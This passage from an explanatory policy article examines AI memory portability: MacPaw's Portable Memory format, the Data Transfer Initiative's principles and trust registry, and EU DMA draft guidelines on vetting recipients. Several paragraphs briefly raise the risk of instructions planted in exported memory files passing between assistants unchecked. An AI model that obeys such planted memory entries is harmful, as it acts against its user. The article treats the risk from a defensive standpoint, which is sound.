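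Selective Memory reduces what the new company receives, but the user still has to download the full archive first and should delete it afterwards. The tool looks for private information and isn't designed to find planted instructions.

Keeping the memory on the user's device removes another risk, a central server that holds many people's records. *Portable Memory*, a 2026 proposal from the software company MacPaw, stores memory in plain files that a person can read and move without an account or an internet connection. A thief or a malicious program may also be able to read them unless the user encrypts the device and keeps it secure. When a cloud model uses the memory, the relevant parts still leave the device.

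The format also preserves information that a receiving program doesn't understand, so that nothing is lost in conversion when the user moves again. But this could carry an unwanted entry from one assistant to the next without any of them checking it. A secure version would need to keep unknown material away from the model until the user had approved it.

### DTI's principles and the trust registry

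Riley's article sets out five principles for AI companies:

- Users can download their personal data or have it sent directly to another AI service.
- This includes data used to personalise the service, but not the model or its training data.
- Transfers follow an open standard and work in both directions.
- Services communicate through open protocols, without unduly restrictive terms.
- Both sides of a direct transfer check each other's security.

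The third principle goes further than any law in the table, because a company that accepted memories from its rivals would also have to supply memories in return. India has a similar rule for financial data. But DTI's principles are voluntary, and the leading company has the least reason to adopt them. They also don't specify whether personal data includes a guess about someone's mood. Riley's definition covers activity data and replies but doesn't mention inferences that the company never showed the user.

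DTI's trust registry puts the fifth principle into practice. It checks whether a company that wants to receive people's data would store it securely, and whether the company's consent screens accurately describe how it will use the data. The registry was near the end of its pilot in March 2026. If the large AI companies all accepted its decisions, a small developer could go through one review instead of one for each company.

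A review happens before the transfer, so it can't guarantee how the recipient will behave a year later. It also does little to show whether a particular file contains a hidden instruction. The registry is therefore most useful against careless or fraudulent recipients.

### Who decides which recipients are safe

Supporters of vetting have a strong argument, because a fake memory app could collect thousands of people's chat histories in a day. In its comments on the draft guidelines from the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, ICLE argues that the guidelines would stop gatekeepers from using the most effective protections and that they treat the risks of data portability less seriously than those of sharing search data.

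The company vetting apps may also benefit from delay. If OpenAI had to approve every app seeking ChatGPT memories, each week of checks would keep some users from leaving. Developers have already complained about the gatekeepers' checks under the DMA. An honest reviewer might also take weeks, so it would be hard to prove that a company was stalling.

In their section on app stores and other apps, the draft guidelines try to distinguish measures that protect users' data from measures that obstruct competition. When several measures would satisfy privacy law, a gatekeeper should choose the one that interferes least with competition, and it should record its measures and the reasons for each. It should not limit outside apps' access to sensitive data more strictly than its own apps' access. Outside developers are responsible for their own GDPR compliance, so the gatekeeper shouldn't dictate how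 they comply. Applied to AI memory, these rules would let a company block a recipient with poor security but not demand a standard that its own apps don't meet.

The European Commission (2026) expected to adopt the final guidelines in the last quarter of 2026. The guidelines will interpret the DMA, so they won't by themselves bring chatbots under it.

Open banking avoids much of this conflict because a financial regulator licenses the apps and banks have to accept them. DTI's registry cannot force an AI company to send data, even to a recipient that has passed vetting. The large platforms that founded the Data Transfer Project also send data, which gives critics a reason to want a regulator in charge. A regulator could set a deadline for each decision and hear appeals, though it might be slow too.

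Strict vetting can also push people towards less safe methods. If Joan has to wait a month for an approved connection, she can instead ask her assistant to list its memories and paste the answer into any app, even one that nobody has vetted.
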